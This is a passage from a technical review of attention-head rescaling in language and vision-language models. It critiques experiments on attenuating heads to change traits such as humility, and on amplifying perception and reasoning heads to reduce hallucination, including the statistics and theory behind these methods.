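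For the first four runs, Sadasivan measured the length of each head's output vector at the last token of a response and averaged it separately over correct and wrong responses. The heads with the largest absolute difference between the two averages got a gain below 1. The fifth run used a ranking based on the direction of the output instead.

| Run | Model | Trait | Change in trait | Change in content |
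|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 4 E2B | Humility | None | 7 points lower |
| 2 | Gemma 4 E2B | Self-checking | Wrong direction | None |
| 3 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility | Not steady as the gain changed | Fell, then recovered |
| 4 | Qwen3.5-0.8B, new random seed | Humility | Wrong direction | Worse |
| 5 | Qwen3.5-0.8B, ranked by direction | Humility | No usable direction found | Not applicable |

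No run improved a trait while preserving content. The third run seemed to succeed, but the fourth repeated its setup with a different random seed, and humility moved the wrong way. The uneven response in the third run was already a reason to doubt it, since a real effect should usually grow as the gain moves further from 1.

The five runs provide limited evidence because they cover only three combinations of model and trait, and the fifth produced no measured change in behaviour. Sadasivan doesn't report the number of heads or the exact gains and ran no control with random heads, so we can't tell whether the 7-point loss came from those particular heads or whether attenuating any heads in a model this small would have caused it. If the test used about 100 questions, as several of Sadasivan's other cooking tests did, the loss amounts to about seven answers, and much of it could be due to chance.

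The ranking also discarded the sign of the difference, a weakness it shares with the gradient score for pruning. Attenuating a head that supports self-checking should reduce self-checking. The second run, where the trait moved the wrong way and content held steady, is consistent with attenuating such a head. Sadasivan tried only gains below 1, so the obvious next test is a gain above 1.

### A large effect size from nearly identical averages

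The fifth run was meant to catch heads whose output changed direction without changing length. For each head, Sadasivan took the average output vector over the correct responses, μ_c, and over the wrong ones, μ_w. The difference between them, v = μ_w − μ_c, is the direction that leads from one average to the other. Projecting each response's output onto v turns it into a single number, on which Cohen's d compares the two groups:

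d = (average of the wrong group − average of the correct group) / typical spread within a group.

A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and the top heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B scored above 1.3. But the cosine similarity between μ_c and μ_w was between 0.96 and 0.998 for these heads, so the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

Both can be true if, for example, the averages are (10, 0) and (10, 1). Their cosine is 0.995. They differ only in the second number, and if responses typically vary by 0.7 on that number, d is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The effect size is large because the spread along v is small, and it doesn't depend on the 10 units the groups share.

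Sadasivan concludes that the high d is an artefact of this small spread and that no straight boundary separates the groups. The ranking also returned heads in the same layers as the ranking by length, rather than a set that the first method missed.

The conclusion about separation is slightly too strong. In the example, the groups differ, and a classifier could sort many of the responses correctly despite the high cosine. A cosine near 1 shows that the difference between the two averages is small compared with the head's whole output. For two averages of equal length, cosines of 0.96 and 0.998 correspond to differences of about 28% and 6% of that length.

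This is a particular problem for rescaling, because a gain multiplies the whole vector. A gain of 0.5 turns the averages in the example into (5, 0) and (5, 0.5). It narrows the gap between the groups by 0.5 and removes 5 units of output unrelated to the gap. Such an intervention could easily damage content without changing the trait. The first Gemma run had that result, but Sadasivan reports the cosines only for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

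A high d can also arise by chance if the same responses are used to define v and to calculate d, as Sadasivan's description suggests they were. Suppose we draw two groups of n responses from a single population, and a head's output has p independent coordinates with equal spread. The group averages will differ slightly in every coordinate by chance, v combines these differences, and d is about √(2p/n). With 64 coordinates and 50 responses per group, d is about 1.6 even though there is no real difference between the groups. Defining v on half the responses and calculating d on the other half would remove this bias.

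### Why the captions changed and the traits did not

The size of the gains may be part of the explanation. Reversing a head changes its contribution ten times as much as reducing its gain to 0.8 does. We can't make the comparison precise without Sadasivan's exact values, but gentle attenuation may have been too weak to change a trait. However, it apparently affected content in at least one run, so stronger attenuation might only have done more damage.

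A more important difference is that individual words express colour. A head can raise the score of "pink" directly, and matching pursuit detects that kind of output. Humility requires the model to hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, so the same phrase can be appropriate in one answer and misplaced in another. Toxicity is somewhere in between, since offensive text often but not always contains offensive words. The interventions on toxicity had a weaker effect than those on colours.

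Sadasivan's fine-tuning experiments show that a model can use the words associated with a trait without gaining the trait. After training, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters used phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in 7.5% of cases, down from 10.5% before training. Amplifying heads that promote hedging words would probably have a similar result.

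These models may also have had little humility to rescale. On 100 cooking questions, the unmodified Gemma 4 E2B sounded confident in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones. Rescaling heads can't make a model distinguish between answers that deserve confidence and answers that don't if it lacks that distinction to begin with.

Still, broad traits are sometimes concentrated in a few heads. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used system prompts to give Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. They computed how each head's average output differed between persona and neutral prompts, then scored the head by how much it contributed to the difference in its layer's output. In each model, three heads in a single layer scored highly for all six personas. Ablating high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-7B sharply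 weakened the personas, while ablating random heads did not. Coherence and scores on a general knowledge test stayed stable.

This method also compares average outputs, so averaging alone does not explain Sadasivan's failure. The persona prompts made the models behave very differently, so the difference was large enough to find. But because the personas came from prompts, the heads may be involved in following style instructions rather than in the traits themselves. That would explain why the same heads mattered for a passionate persona and a helpless one. Sadasivan was trying to change how models behave by default, which may well be harder. Izawa and colleagues strengthened personas by adding steering vectors to the heads, so their results don't show whether a gain above 1 would have worked.

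Model size may also matter. Sadasivan's models had at most 2.3 billion effective parameters, while the successful experiments used models with 7 billion or more. Small models may have fewer specialised heads and depend more on each head. But specialisation does not simply increase with size. Izawa and colleagues found that persona heads were spread over several layers in models with 12 and 30 billion parameters, and head reversal worked less cleanly in Gemma3-12B than in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The studies also differ in their targets, gains and selection methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

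Basile and colleagues and Sadasivan both selected heads by correlation, but the correlation Basile and colleagues used was more informative. A high matching-pursuit score means a head's output lies along the vectors of particular words, which is a reason to expect those words to change when the head is rescaled. Sadasivan used the difference in output length between correct and wrong responses, which could come from the topic, style or difficulty of the question and need not be related to humility.

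Other researchers have tried to get closer to identifying which heads cause a behaviour. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a head's output is both necessary and sufficient for toxic text, after adjusting for features that the heads share, such as topic and style. Their method uses added vectors rather than gains, and it reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the alternatives they compared it with. They still compute the score from recorded outputs and do not claim to have fully identified the causes. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, trial ablation, to study personalisation, which is closer to a trait than to a word. A head scores highly if removing it makes the model worse at predicting the response that suits a given user. Ablation on held-out examples would have shown whether Sadasivan's top heads affected humility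 at all.

Sadasivan limits the negative result to attenuating heads chosen from recorded outputs, for humility in both models and self-checking in Gemma 4 E2B. It does not rule out success in larger models, with other traits, or with interventions on the value vectors, the feed-forward layers or the residual stream. Sadasivan also notes that the trait scores depend on another language model's judgement, and that results might differ in subjects such as programming, where one can check an answer by running the code.

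## Amplifying perception and reasoning heads in image-reasoning models

Most of the large effects so far came from weakening or reversing heads. Lu and colleagues instead favour only amplifying them, and tested this on models that take an image and a question and write out intermediate steps before answering. One version of their paper is titled *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* (2025). Hallucination here means a statement that contradicts the image or the model's own earlier steps.

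Training a model to reason at length seems to make this problem worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from on five perception benchmarks. The reasoning models hallucinated more at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues suggest two causes. In "perceptual bias", early layers spread their attention too thinly over the image and miss the relevant part. In "reasoning drift", later layers lose track of steps the model has already written, sometimes because they are still attending to the image. To address both, they amplify early heads that attend to the image and later heads that attend to text.

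### The selection rule

The rule is a version of selection by attention mass. A head's image share is the fraction of its attention that falls on image tokens, averaged over all token positions. Two thresholds and two layer boundaries then determine the gain:

- A head is a perception head if it lies at or before the perception boundary and its image share is at or above the upper threshold.
- A head is a reasoning head if it lies at or after the reasoning boundary and its image share is at or below the lower threshold.
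- Every other head keeps a gain of 1.

The three models were Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which uses about 2.8 of its 16 billion parameters at a time, and two 7-billion-parameter models derived from Qwen2.5-VL, Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision. Each had its own settings:

| Model | Perception heads: layers, image share, gain | Reasoning heads: layers, image share, gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | up to 10, at least 0.27, 1.20 | from 5, at most 0.01, 1.40 |
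| Ocean-R1 | up to 7, at least 0.22, 1.16 | from 3, at most 0.01, 1.30 |
| R1-Onevision | up to 7, at least 0.30, 1.20 | from 3, at most 0.01, 1.30 |

In layer 5 of Ocean-R1, for example, a head with an image share of 0.35 gets a gain of 1.16, a head with a share of 0.10 keeps a gain of 1, and a head with a share of 0.005 gets a gain of 1.30. In layer 20, a head with a share of 0.35 would also keep a gain of 1, because perception heads must be in the early layers. The method computes the shares while the model runs, so the chosen heads can differ between inputs.

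These gains are small compared with the gain of 5 that Basile and colleagues used on colour heads.

A head can meet the rule for a perception or reasoning head without doing perception or reasoning. If image tokens make up half of a prompt, a head that attends evenly to all tokens gives the image at least roughly half of its attention, well above any of the thresholds, without singling out anything in the picture. Because the first token is usually text, a head that uses it as an attention sink can easily have an image share below 0.01 and so count as a reasoning head. The layer boundary does little to exclude such heads, because Ocean-R1 has 28 layers and its reasoning heads can lie anywhere from layer 3 onwards.

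### Results on five benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks test mathematics. MathVista has questions about charts, diagrams and everyday scenes, and MathVision has problems from mathematics competitions. HallusionBench pairs 346 figures, some of them optical illusions or altered images, with 1,129 questions designed to expose hallucination. MMStar keeps only questions that require the image, and SEED-Bench covers a broad range of visual skills.

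Accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The table gives each model's largest and smallest change.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified (%) | Amplified (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | MMStar | 59.76 ± 0.49 | 66.49 ± 1.32 | +6.73 |
| Kimi-VL | HallusionBench | 64.76 ± 0.52 | 68.19 ± 1.07 | +3.43 |
| Ocean-R1 | SEED-Bench | 59.76 ± 0.92 | 66.51 ± 1.07 | +6.75 |
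| Ocean-R1 | HallusionBench | 49.41 ± 0.61 | 53.64 ± 1.58 | +4.23 |
| R1-Onevision | MathVision | 33.54 ± 0.72 | 39.12 ± 0.44 | +5.58 |
| R1-Onevision | MathVista | 59.92 ± 1.13 | 60.09 ± 1.48 | +0.17 |

Lu and colleagues do not define the ± figures, which could be standard deviations over repeated runs. Whatever they are, the change for R1-Onevision on MathVista is far too small to count as an improvement. On average, Ocean-R1 gained 5.4 points, Kimi-VL 4.8 and R1-Onevision 2.2.

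One version of the paper summarizes these results as an average improvement of 5% and a maximum of 15% in its abstract, but 8% and 20% in its introduction. In the results table, the gains average 4.2 points and reach at most 6.75. Some of the difference may come from quoting relative changes, since a rise from 20% to 26% is a gain of 6 points but a relative improvement of 30%.

The way researchers run a benchmark can change a model's score by as much as these gains. *R1-Onevision* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports 64.1% on MathVista, about 4 points above the score that Lu and colleagues measured for the same model with or without amplification. The prompts or the grading may have differed. This doesn't invalidate comparisons within one set-up, but the amplified scores may not be the best these models can do.

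Amplification also did better than three existing methods that reduce hallucination without retraining. AGLA, which gives the model a second view of the image that highlights the regions relevant to the question, improved accuracy by an average of 1.2 points. VCD, which discounts words that the model would also favour if the image were blurred, added only 0.2. CGD, which uses a separate image-matching model to choose between candidate sentences, lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points. CGD was designed for captions and may be unsuited to long chains of reasoning, so the win over it is not very informative.

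The method added little running time. A batch of HallusionBench questions took 103 seconds instead of 101, and the increase on the other benchmarks ranged from nothing to 5.1%. AGLA added between 4.8% and 67.3%, and CGD more than tripled the time on every benchmark. However, the selection rule requires the full table of attention weights, which the fastest implementations of attention avoid storing. Lu and colleagues built their method into a slower implementation that stores it. For an operator who now uses a fast implementation, running time would probably increase by more than 5%.

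All five benchmarks score the final answer, so they measure hallucination only indirectly. In one worked example, the image contains a version of Ronald Reagan's Berlin Wall speech with Brezhnev's name in place of Gorbachev's, and the question is whether the text is addressing Gorbachev. The unmodified model answers yes, apparently relying on what it knows about the speech. With amplification, the model correctly answers no, but its reasoning falsely states that the image also refers to Gorbachev. HallusionBench would count this response as a success despite the hallucination.

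### When amplification lowered accuracy

To separate the effects of the two groups, Lu and colleagues amplified each one alone. They describe these runs as ablations, but a head outside the amplified group kept its normal gain of 1. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Perception heads only | Reasoning heads only | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
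| Kimi-VL, MathVision | 56.24 | 58.54 | 62.84 | 60.54 |
| Ocean-R1, HallusionBench | 49.41 | 48.15 | 54.37 | 53.64 |
| Ocean-R1, MMStar | 45.24 | 43.73 | 50.48 | 50.77 |
| R1-Onevision, MathVision | 33.54 | 33.90 | 29.63 | 39.12 |
| R1-Onevision, MMStar | 56.26 | 57.77 | 53.73 | 58.02 |
| R1-Onevision, SEED-Bench | 68.48 | 71.23 | 68.51 | 69.52 |

Across the three models and five benchmarks, 6 of the 30 runs that amplified a single group of heads scored below the unmodified model. Amplifying the reasoning heads of R1-Onevision lowered its score on competition mathematics by 3.9 points, and amplifying the perception heads of Ocean-R1 lowered its scores on two benchmarks that depend on perceiving the image correctly. No head had a gain below 1 in any of these runs, so amplification alone caused the drops.

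Some of these drops could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues used a reduced version of MathVision with 304 problems, so a drop of 3.9 points is 12 problems. Every MMStar accuracy they report is within 0.03 of a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that they used about 400 of its 1,500 questions. If so, Ocean-R1's loss of 1.5 points on MMStar is six questions. If one answer in five changes between two runs, chance alone typically produces a difference of 2 to 3 points on tests of this size, so no individual drop is conclusive.

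The evidence for a difference between amplifying one group and amplifying both is much stronger. On MathVision, R1-Onevision scored 9.5 points higher with both groups amplified than with the reasoning heads alone, a difference of 29 of the 304 problems. If the two effects had added up, the small gain from the perception heads and the loss from the reasoning heads would have put the model at about 30%, but it reached 39%. Kimi-VL showed the opposite pattern on MMStar, where amplifying the perception heads alone added 6.7 points and the reasoning heads alone added 3.5, but amplifying both added only 6.7.

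In 4 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, amplifying both groups of heads gave lower accuracy than amplifying the better group alone. The difference was 2.3 points for Kimi-VL on MathVision and 1.7 points for R1-Onevision on SEED-Bench. Amplifying a head may thus help when the others are at normal strength but hurt when the others' strength has also been changed. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they ablated groups of heads that recall facts.

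Lu and colleagues conclude that perception heads mostly affect visual tasks while reasoning heads drive the gains in mathematics. Their results give this little support. Amplifying the expected group gave the higher accuracy in 9 of the 15 combinations, little more than the 7 or 8 expected by chance. In Ocean-R1, perception heads helped most with competition mathematics, and reasoning heads did more for all three visual benchmarks. The rule may have found heads worth amplifying but misidentified what they do.

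Normalisation might explain the interaction in R1-Onevision. A mathematics problem with a diagram requires information from both the image and the text. Because of normalisation, amplifying heads that attend to text shrinks everything else in the residual stream, including the information earlier heads extracted from the image. Amplifying the perception heads as well could restore the balance. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why amplifying the text-attending heads alone helped in Ocean-R1.

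The gains may also be wrong for amplifying one group alone. If the operator chose 1.30 for reasoning heads because it worked well alongside amplified perception heads, another value might be better when the perception heads stay at 1. The single-group runs show that these gains can do harm when applied to only one group, but a different gain above 1 might still have helped.

### Gains, boundaries and numbers of heads

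Lu and colleagues ran three sweeps on Ocean-R1, varying the gains in the first. Accuracy on MathVista and MMStar peaked near the default gains of 1.16 for perception heads and 1.30 for reasoning heads. The reasoning gain had a fairly steady effect, and setting it to 1.10 already gave an improvement of about 10%. Results for the perception gain fluctuated more between benchmarks.

The introduction to one version of the paper describes a test of more than 24 scaling strategies in which a factor of 1.14 "consistently achieved the best trade-off", but none of the three models uses 1.14 for either group of heads. The sweep also shows an improvement of about 15% on MathVista at the default gains, whereas the main results for the same model and gains show 4.7 points, or 9% in relative terms. These discrepancies may come from different versions of the experiment or different baselines.

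The second sweep tested more than 150 combinations of layer boundaries, with a gap of 27.4% between the best and the worst. Accuracy on SEED-Bench was highest with a perception boundary between layers 5 and 9 and a reasoning boundary between layers 2 and 5. Accuracy on MathVision was highest with a reasoning boundary around layer 10. Using one configuration for both kinds of question therefore means losing some accuracy on at least one of them.

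Results were also good with a reasoning boundary around layer 24, but poor with one between layers 10 and 17. Moving the boundary later only removes heads from the reasoning group, so if accuracy recovers when it moves from layer 15 to layer 24, amplifying the text-attending heads in between was probably harmful. Yet Lu and colleagues credit the correct answer in the Brezhnev example to stronger reasoning heads in layers 10 to 23. The same heads may help with one question and hurt on another, and a benchmark average would hide this.

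In the third sweep, looser thresholds added more heads to the amplified set. Performance was best with about 6% of the heads amplified. It gradually worsened as the set grew to about 18%, and an error measure that Lu and colleagues don't define rose from 0.59 to 5.7. They attribute this to dilution by less useful heads. But amplifying an irrelevant head would be largely harmless, so some of the added heads probably pushed the model away from the right answer or disrupted later layers.

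The exact limit is unclear, because Lu and colleagues also report strong performance with 50 to 150 heads. Ocean-R1 has 784 heads, so that range is 6.4% to 19% of them, and its upper end is the same size as the set for which they report deterioration.

### How far tuning may have inflated the gains

Lu and colleagues ran these sweeps largely on the benchmarks they use to report their final results. They chose Ocean-R1's layer boundaries after looking at accuracy on benchmarks including SEED-Bench and MathVision. The gain sweep included MathVista and MMStar, with the same evaluation set-up as the main results. The default gains are those at the peak. They don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning.

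Choosing settings this way inflates the final score. If 24 settings had no effect and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 4 points above the average, close to the improvement Lu and colleagues report. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring settings produce similar answers and a single setting had to do well on several benchmarks.

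Tuning probably doesn't explain the entire improvement. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and R1-Onevision, which has the same boundaries and reasoning gain as Ocean-R1, still improved on four benchmarks by 1.0 to 5.6 points. But the model used for the sweeps improved the most and R1-Onevision the least, as one would expect if tuning contributed. The average improvement on new questions is probably positive but below 4.2 points.

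Lu and colleagues do not report amplifying an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, a control that helped with the captions. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much the image share contributes and how much would come from slightly strengthening almost any 50 heads and then picking the best gain.

### The missing comparison with attenuation

None of the experiments compares amplification with attenuation. Every gain in the main results and the single-group runs is 1 or higher, and the three competing methods do not rescale heads. Lu and colleagues give only theoretical reasons for preferring amplification.

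For the worked examples, they did compute a score that could have guided such a comparison, the gradient score that Michel and colleagues had used for pruning. They note that a positive value marks a potentially harmful head, but they too took absolute values, to map which heads mattered. Keeping the sign would have given them a list of heads to attenuate on some questions and test on others. It would also have shown whether they had amplified any of those heads.

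## Testing the argument that amplifying alone is safer

In their paper's supplement, Lu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that amplifying the chosen heads yields "a guaranteed positive gain", while policies that also attenuate heads do no better on average and probably do worse. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on an assumption about the attenuated heads. That assumption can fail when an operator has good reason to suspect those heads.

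### How the ranking follows

The argument starts from what its proponents call the minimal-editing principle, which is to amplify heads that have proved useful and leave alone any head whose function is uncertain, since it may be useful too.

To compare policies, Lu and colleagues give every amplified head the same gain α, above 1, and every attenuated head the same gain β, below 1. Suppose a mixed policy amplifies the same heads as an amplify-only policy and also attenuates some others, whose outputs add up to O_att. Then

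mixed output − amplify-only output = (β − 1) · O_att.

If β is 0.5, the mixed policy removes half of O_att. The equation also holds for the two-way policy, where O_att includes every head outside the amplified group.

People who argue that amplifying alone is safer treat this term as the downside of attenuation. But amplification also changes the layer's output, by (α − 1) times the combined output of the amplified heads. That change cancels out of the equation only because both policies include it. The equation therefore describes how the policies differ but doesn't show which is better.

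For that, one needs a measure of usefulness. Let v be a direction in the residual stream that favours the correct answer. The usefulness of head h is the dot product u_h = O_h · v, which is positive if the head pushes towards that answer. Changing the gains moves the layer's output along v by

Δ ≈ Σ (γ_h − 1) · u_h, summed over all heads.

Heads with a gain of 1 contribute nothing to this sum.

The last step is to assume that the attenuated heads have a combined usefulness of zero or more on average. Since β − 1 is negative, attenuating them then lowers Δ or leaves it unchanged on average. An attenuate-only policy therefore can't be expected to help, and neither the mixed nor the two-way policy can be expected to beat amplifying alone.

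An invented example shows how much the result depends on this step. It has five heads with usefulness 2, 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, an amplifying gain of 1.2 and an attenuating gain of 0.5. The first two heads are the ones to amplify and the last two are the ones to attenuate, but the two-way policy also attenuates the third. In the right-hand column, only the fifth head's usefulness is different.

| Policy | Δ if the fifth head is at 0.2 | Δ if the fifth head is at −1 |
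|---|---|---|
| Amplify-only | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Attenuate-only | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Mixed | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| Two-way | +0.05 | +0.65 |

Amplifying alone ranks first when the fifth head is at 0.2, as Lu and colleagues say, but third when the attenuated group contains one harmful head.

Their ranking also requires the amplified heads to have positive usefulness, which is not guaranteed. They choose those heads by layer and image share, not by u_h, and 6 of their 30 single-group runs lowered accuracy.

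### How useful is an average head?

Lu and colleagues support the assumption with a single reference, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). That paper is about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. It does show that heads can have several functions. For example, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model copies repeated text and also helps translate between English, French and German.

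But a head's usefulness can't be a fixed number, as an example from Olsson and colleagues shows. They tracked a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book as induction heads formed during training. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies in this way has positive usefulness on "Dursleys" and negative on "Potter".

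Nam and colleagues give better evidence about proportions. In their fits, 25.6% of heads facilitated the syntax tasks and 63.0% were irrelevant, which leaves about 11% that could be interfering. For mathematics, the remainder is about 8%. A head picked at random is therefore much more likely to be useful or irrelevant than harmful.

This is a good argument against the two-way policy. Amplifying 50 of the 784 heads in Ocean-R1 and attenuating the other 734 would treat nearly every head as suspect, and the average is the right thing to consider for a group that large.

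There is also a theoretical reason, which Lu and colleagues don't discuss, to expect the average to be close to zero rather than clearly positive. Let v be the direction that reduces the model's prediction loss fastest. Then u_h is the gradient score from pruning with its sign reversed. If a gain of 1.01 on some head lowered the average loss over the training data, training could have made the same change by enlarging that head's weights. In a fully trained model, each head's usefulness should therefore average about zero over the training data. This result is only approximate because real models are not fully trained, and later fine-tuning moves them further from this point.

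If small changes to a head's scale have roughly zero average effect over the training data, a head that is useful for mathematics must be slightly harmful on some other part of that data, and amplifying it worsens performance there. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, prove an extreme version of this for a toy model, in which removing one head helps one task and harms another. The zero average applies only to small changes, so removing a head entirely can still harm performance on almost every task.

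### The break-even point for a suspect head

With an attenuate-only or mixed policy, the operator chooses which heads to turn down. If the operator chooses them based on evidence of harm, the average over all heads is the wrong measure of the policy's safety.

Suppose a suspect head is harmful with probability p, in which case its usefulness is −a, and otherwise useful, with usefulness b. Lu and colleagues don't work out this case, but their formula gives the expected change from a gain of β as

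(1 − β) · [p · a − (1 − p) · b].

This is positive when

p > b / (a + b).

If the head's possible harm and benefit are the same size, attenuating it helps on average when p, the probability that the head is harmful, exceeds 50%. If the benefit would be three times as large as the harm, p has to exceed 75%. The gain β affects the size of the expected change but not its sign. For this head, assuming that attenuated heads are not harmful on average is the same as assuming that p is at or below the break-even point, which is the question at issue.

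The value of b should include the head's effects outside the target task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines a head in GPT-2 Small that had seemed harmful in several narrow tests because it favoured wrong answers. Across the training data, however, the head suppresses naive copying and makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall. An operator who judged it by one of those tests would have set b far too low.

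Passing the break-even point may take more than one trial ablation. Suppose 10% of heads are harmful, and a trial flags 80% of the harmful heads and 10% of the others. Of every 100 heads, it flags 8 harmful ones and 9 others, so a flagged head has a 47% probability of being harmful. That is just short of break-even when a and b are equal. If a second, independent trial on new examples also flags the head, the probability rises to 88%. These error rates are invented, and a real selection score may be far less informative, as Sadasivan's large effect sizes for nearly identical averages suggest.

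The two trials must also measure something stable. Nam and colleagues found that between 51% and 59% of heads, depending on the model, interfered with the syntax tasks in at least one of ten fits, but at most 0.2% did so in all ten. If each fit had labelled a random 11% of heads as interfering, about 69% would have received the label at least once. The real labels were only somewhat more consistent than that, so an "interfering" label from one fit is a weak predictor of the head's label in the next.

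Within a single fit, however, the labels were reliable. Ablating the heads with the highest interference scores, while holding the other gates at their fitted values, made the correct text more probable. The value of p therefore depends on what the operator does to the other heads, and a head that appears to interfere in the unmodified model needs to be tested again after the other gains have changed.

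In at least one case, attenuation alone produced a large improvement after trial ablation had identified which heads to attenuate. *SEAL* (2025), a paper on improving retrieval from long texts, reports that a gain of 0.9 on heads whose removal had improved retrieval raised accuracy from 32% to 56% on inputs of 31,000 tokens. The same gain on heads whose removal had reduced retrieval caused a large drop in accuracy. Combining a gain of 0.9 on the first group with 1.1 on the second raised accuracy above 56%.

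Amplification has a break-even point of its own. Suppose a head that seems useful really is useful with probability q, and is otherwise harmful, with the same sizes b and a. A gain of α changes Δ by an average of

(α − 1) · [q · b − (1 − q) · a],

which is positive when q > a / (a + b). If a and b are equal, the operator again needs to be more than 50% confident. The formula sets no lower standard of evidence for amplifying a head than for attenuating one.

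Attention mass alone may not meet that standard. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes many heads that attended strongly to the words needed to resolve an ambiguity, yet raising that attention to 99% did not improve accuracy. For two of these heads, lowering it to as little as 1% did not significantly reduce accuracy. These experiments changed attention weights rather than gains, so they are relevant to selecting heads but not to the effect of amplifying them.

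Lu and colleagues also call attenuation "less stable", although their inequalities compare only averages, not how much results vary. If a head has an even chance of having usefulness 1 or −1, a gain of 1.3 changes Δ by +0.3 or −0.3, and so does a gain of 0.7. The risk depends on the uncertainty about the head and the size of the change in gain, which are the same in both cases.

### Normalisation also turns other heads down

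Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for Δ leaves out normalisation. The omission matters because the attraction of an amplify-only policy is that it leaves the other heads undisturbed.

Suppose the residual stream consists of three parts at right angles to one another: an earlier stream of length 3, a useful head's output of length 1 and another head's output of length 1. The total length is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.32. Dividing each part by the total gives its share in the normalised copy that the next layer receives. (The squares of the shares add up to 1, not the shares themselves.)

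| Intervention | Earlier stream | Useful head | Other head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Double the useful head | 0.802 | 0.535 | 0.267 |
| Halve the other head | 0.937 | 0.312 | 0.156 |

Doubling the useful head's gain reduces the other head's share from 0.302 to 0.267, even though the other head's gain is still 1. Because normalisation removes any overall scale, the next layer receives exactly the same input as if the operator had set the useful head's gain to 1.77 and the gain of everything else, including the earlier stream, to 0.89. An amplify-only policy therefore has the same effect on the next layer as amplifying some parts and attenuating the rest.

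Halving the other head produces the same 2:1 ratio between the heads as doubling the useful one, but it leaves the useful head a third as long as the earlier stream, whereas doubling makes it two-thirds as long. If the useful head only needs to outweigh the other head, halving the other head is the smaller edit. It removes a vector of length 0.5 and turns the stream by about 9 degrees, while doubling the useful head adds a vector of length 1 and turns the stream by about 15 degrees. Lu and colleagues say that an intervention should be as small as possible, and by that standard attenuation is better in this example. If the useful head's information is too faint compared with the earlier stream, amplification is the better choice, because halving the other head barely changes that ratio.

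The side effect is usually much smaller than in this example, where a gain of 1.3 instead of 2 would reduce the other head's share by only 3%. But Lu and colleagues amplify dozens of heads across many layers, so small reductions can add up.

Normalisation also makes u_h less reliable. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant, a simplification that *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes. This is exact when splitting up an output the model has already produced, but a gain changes the divisor. If a head's output points in the same direction as the whole stream, amplifying it lengthens the stream but doesn't change the normalised copy, even though the head can have a high u_h.

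The resulting error can be large. In a video model studied in *READ* (2026), 32 to 44% of the answer direction lay along the stream and so had no effect on the answer. That model is not a standard transformer, so the figure is only a rough guide to what to expect in one.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that cancellation by a later head can even leave a direct projection such as u_h positive for a head whose overall effect is negative. Trial ablation avoids this error because it includes the later layers' response.

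### When a gain overshoots

According to the formula, if a gain of 1.2 helps, a gain of 2 helps five times as much and a gain of 10 helps 45 times as much. In practice, pushing further along a useful direction can make the answer worse.

Suppose a model is completing "She felt" and gives "fine" a score of 3, "happy" a score of 1 and "ecstatic" a score of −2. A head in the last layer contributes 1 to the score for "happy" and 2 to the score for "ecstatic". We want "happy", so we amplify the head. Ignoring normalisation, the softmax gives "happy" a probability of 12% at a gain of 1, 45% at a gain of 3.5 and 12% again at a gain of 6. The score for "happy" rises steadily while the score for "fine" stays at 3, but the score for "ecstatic" rises twice as fast as the score for "happy" and eventually overtakes it.

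Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this pattern is typical when a steering vector is added to a simplified language model. As the strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, while that of a few words keeps rising. They saw the same pattern in real models. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on commonsense and mathematics questions also rose with the steering strength, then began to fall at the highest setting.

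One can estimate how far a change in gain is safe by including a penalty for curvature. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, do this for a method that reduces attention to some tokens in a prompt and increases attention to others. They prove that the first-order improvement, minus a term that grows with the square of the change, is a lower limit on the true improvement. The same inequality holds for any sufficiently smooth score, so we can apply it to a gain on a head:

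improvement ≥ (γ − 1) · u_h − (k/2) · (γ − 1)².

k is larger when the score curves more sharply or the head's output vector is longer. If k = 1 and a head has usefulness 0.3, the guaranteed improvement is greatest at a gain of 1.3 and falls to zero at 1.6. For a harmful head with usefulness −0.3, it is greatest at 0.7 and falls to zero at 0.4, so this inequality doesn't justify ablating the head, which means setting its gain to 0. Larger changes might still help, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

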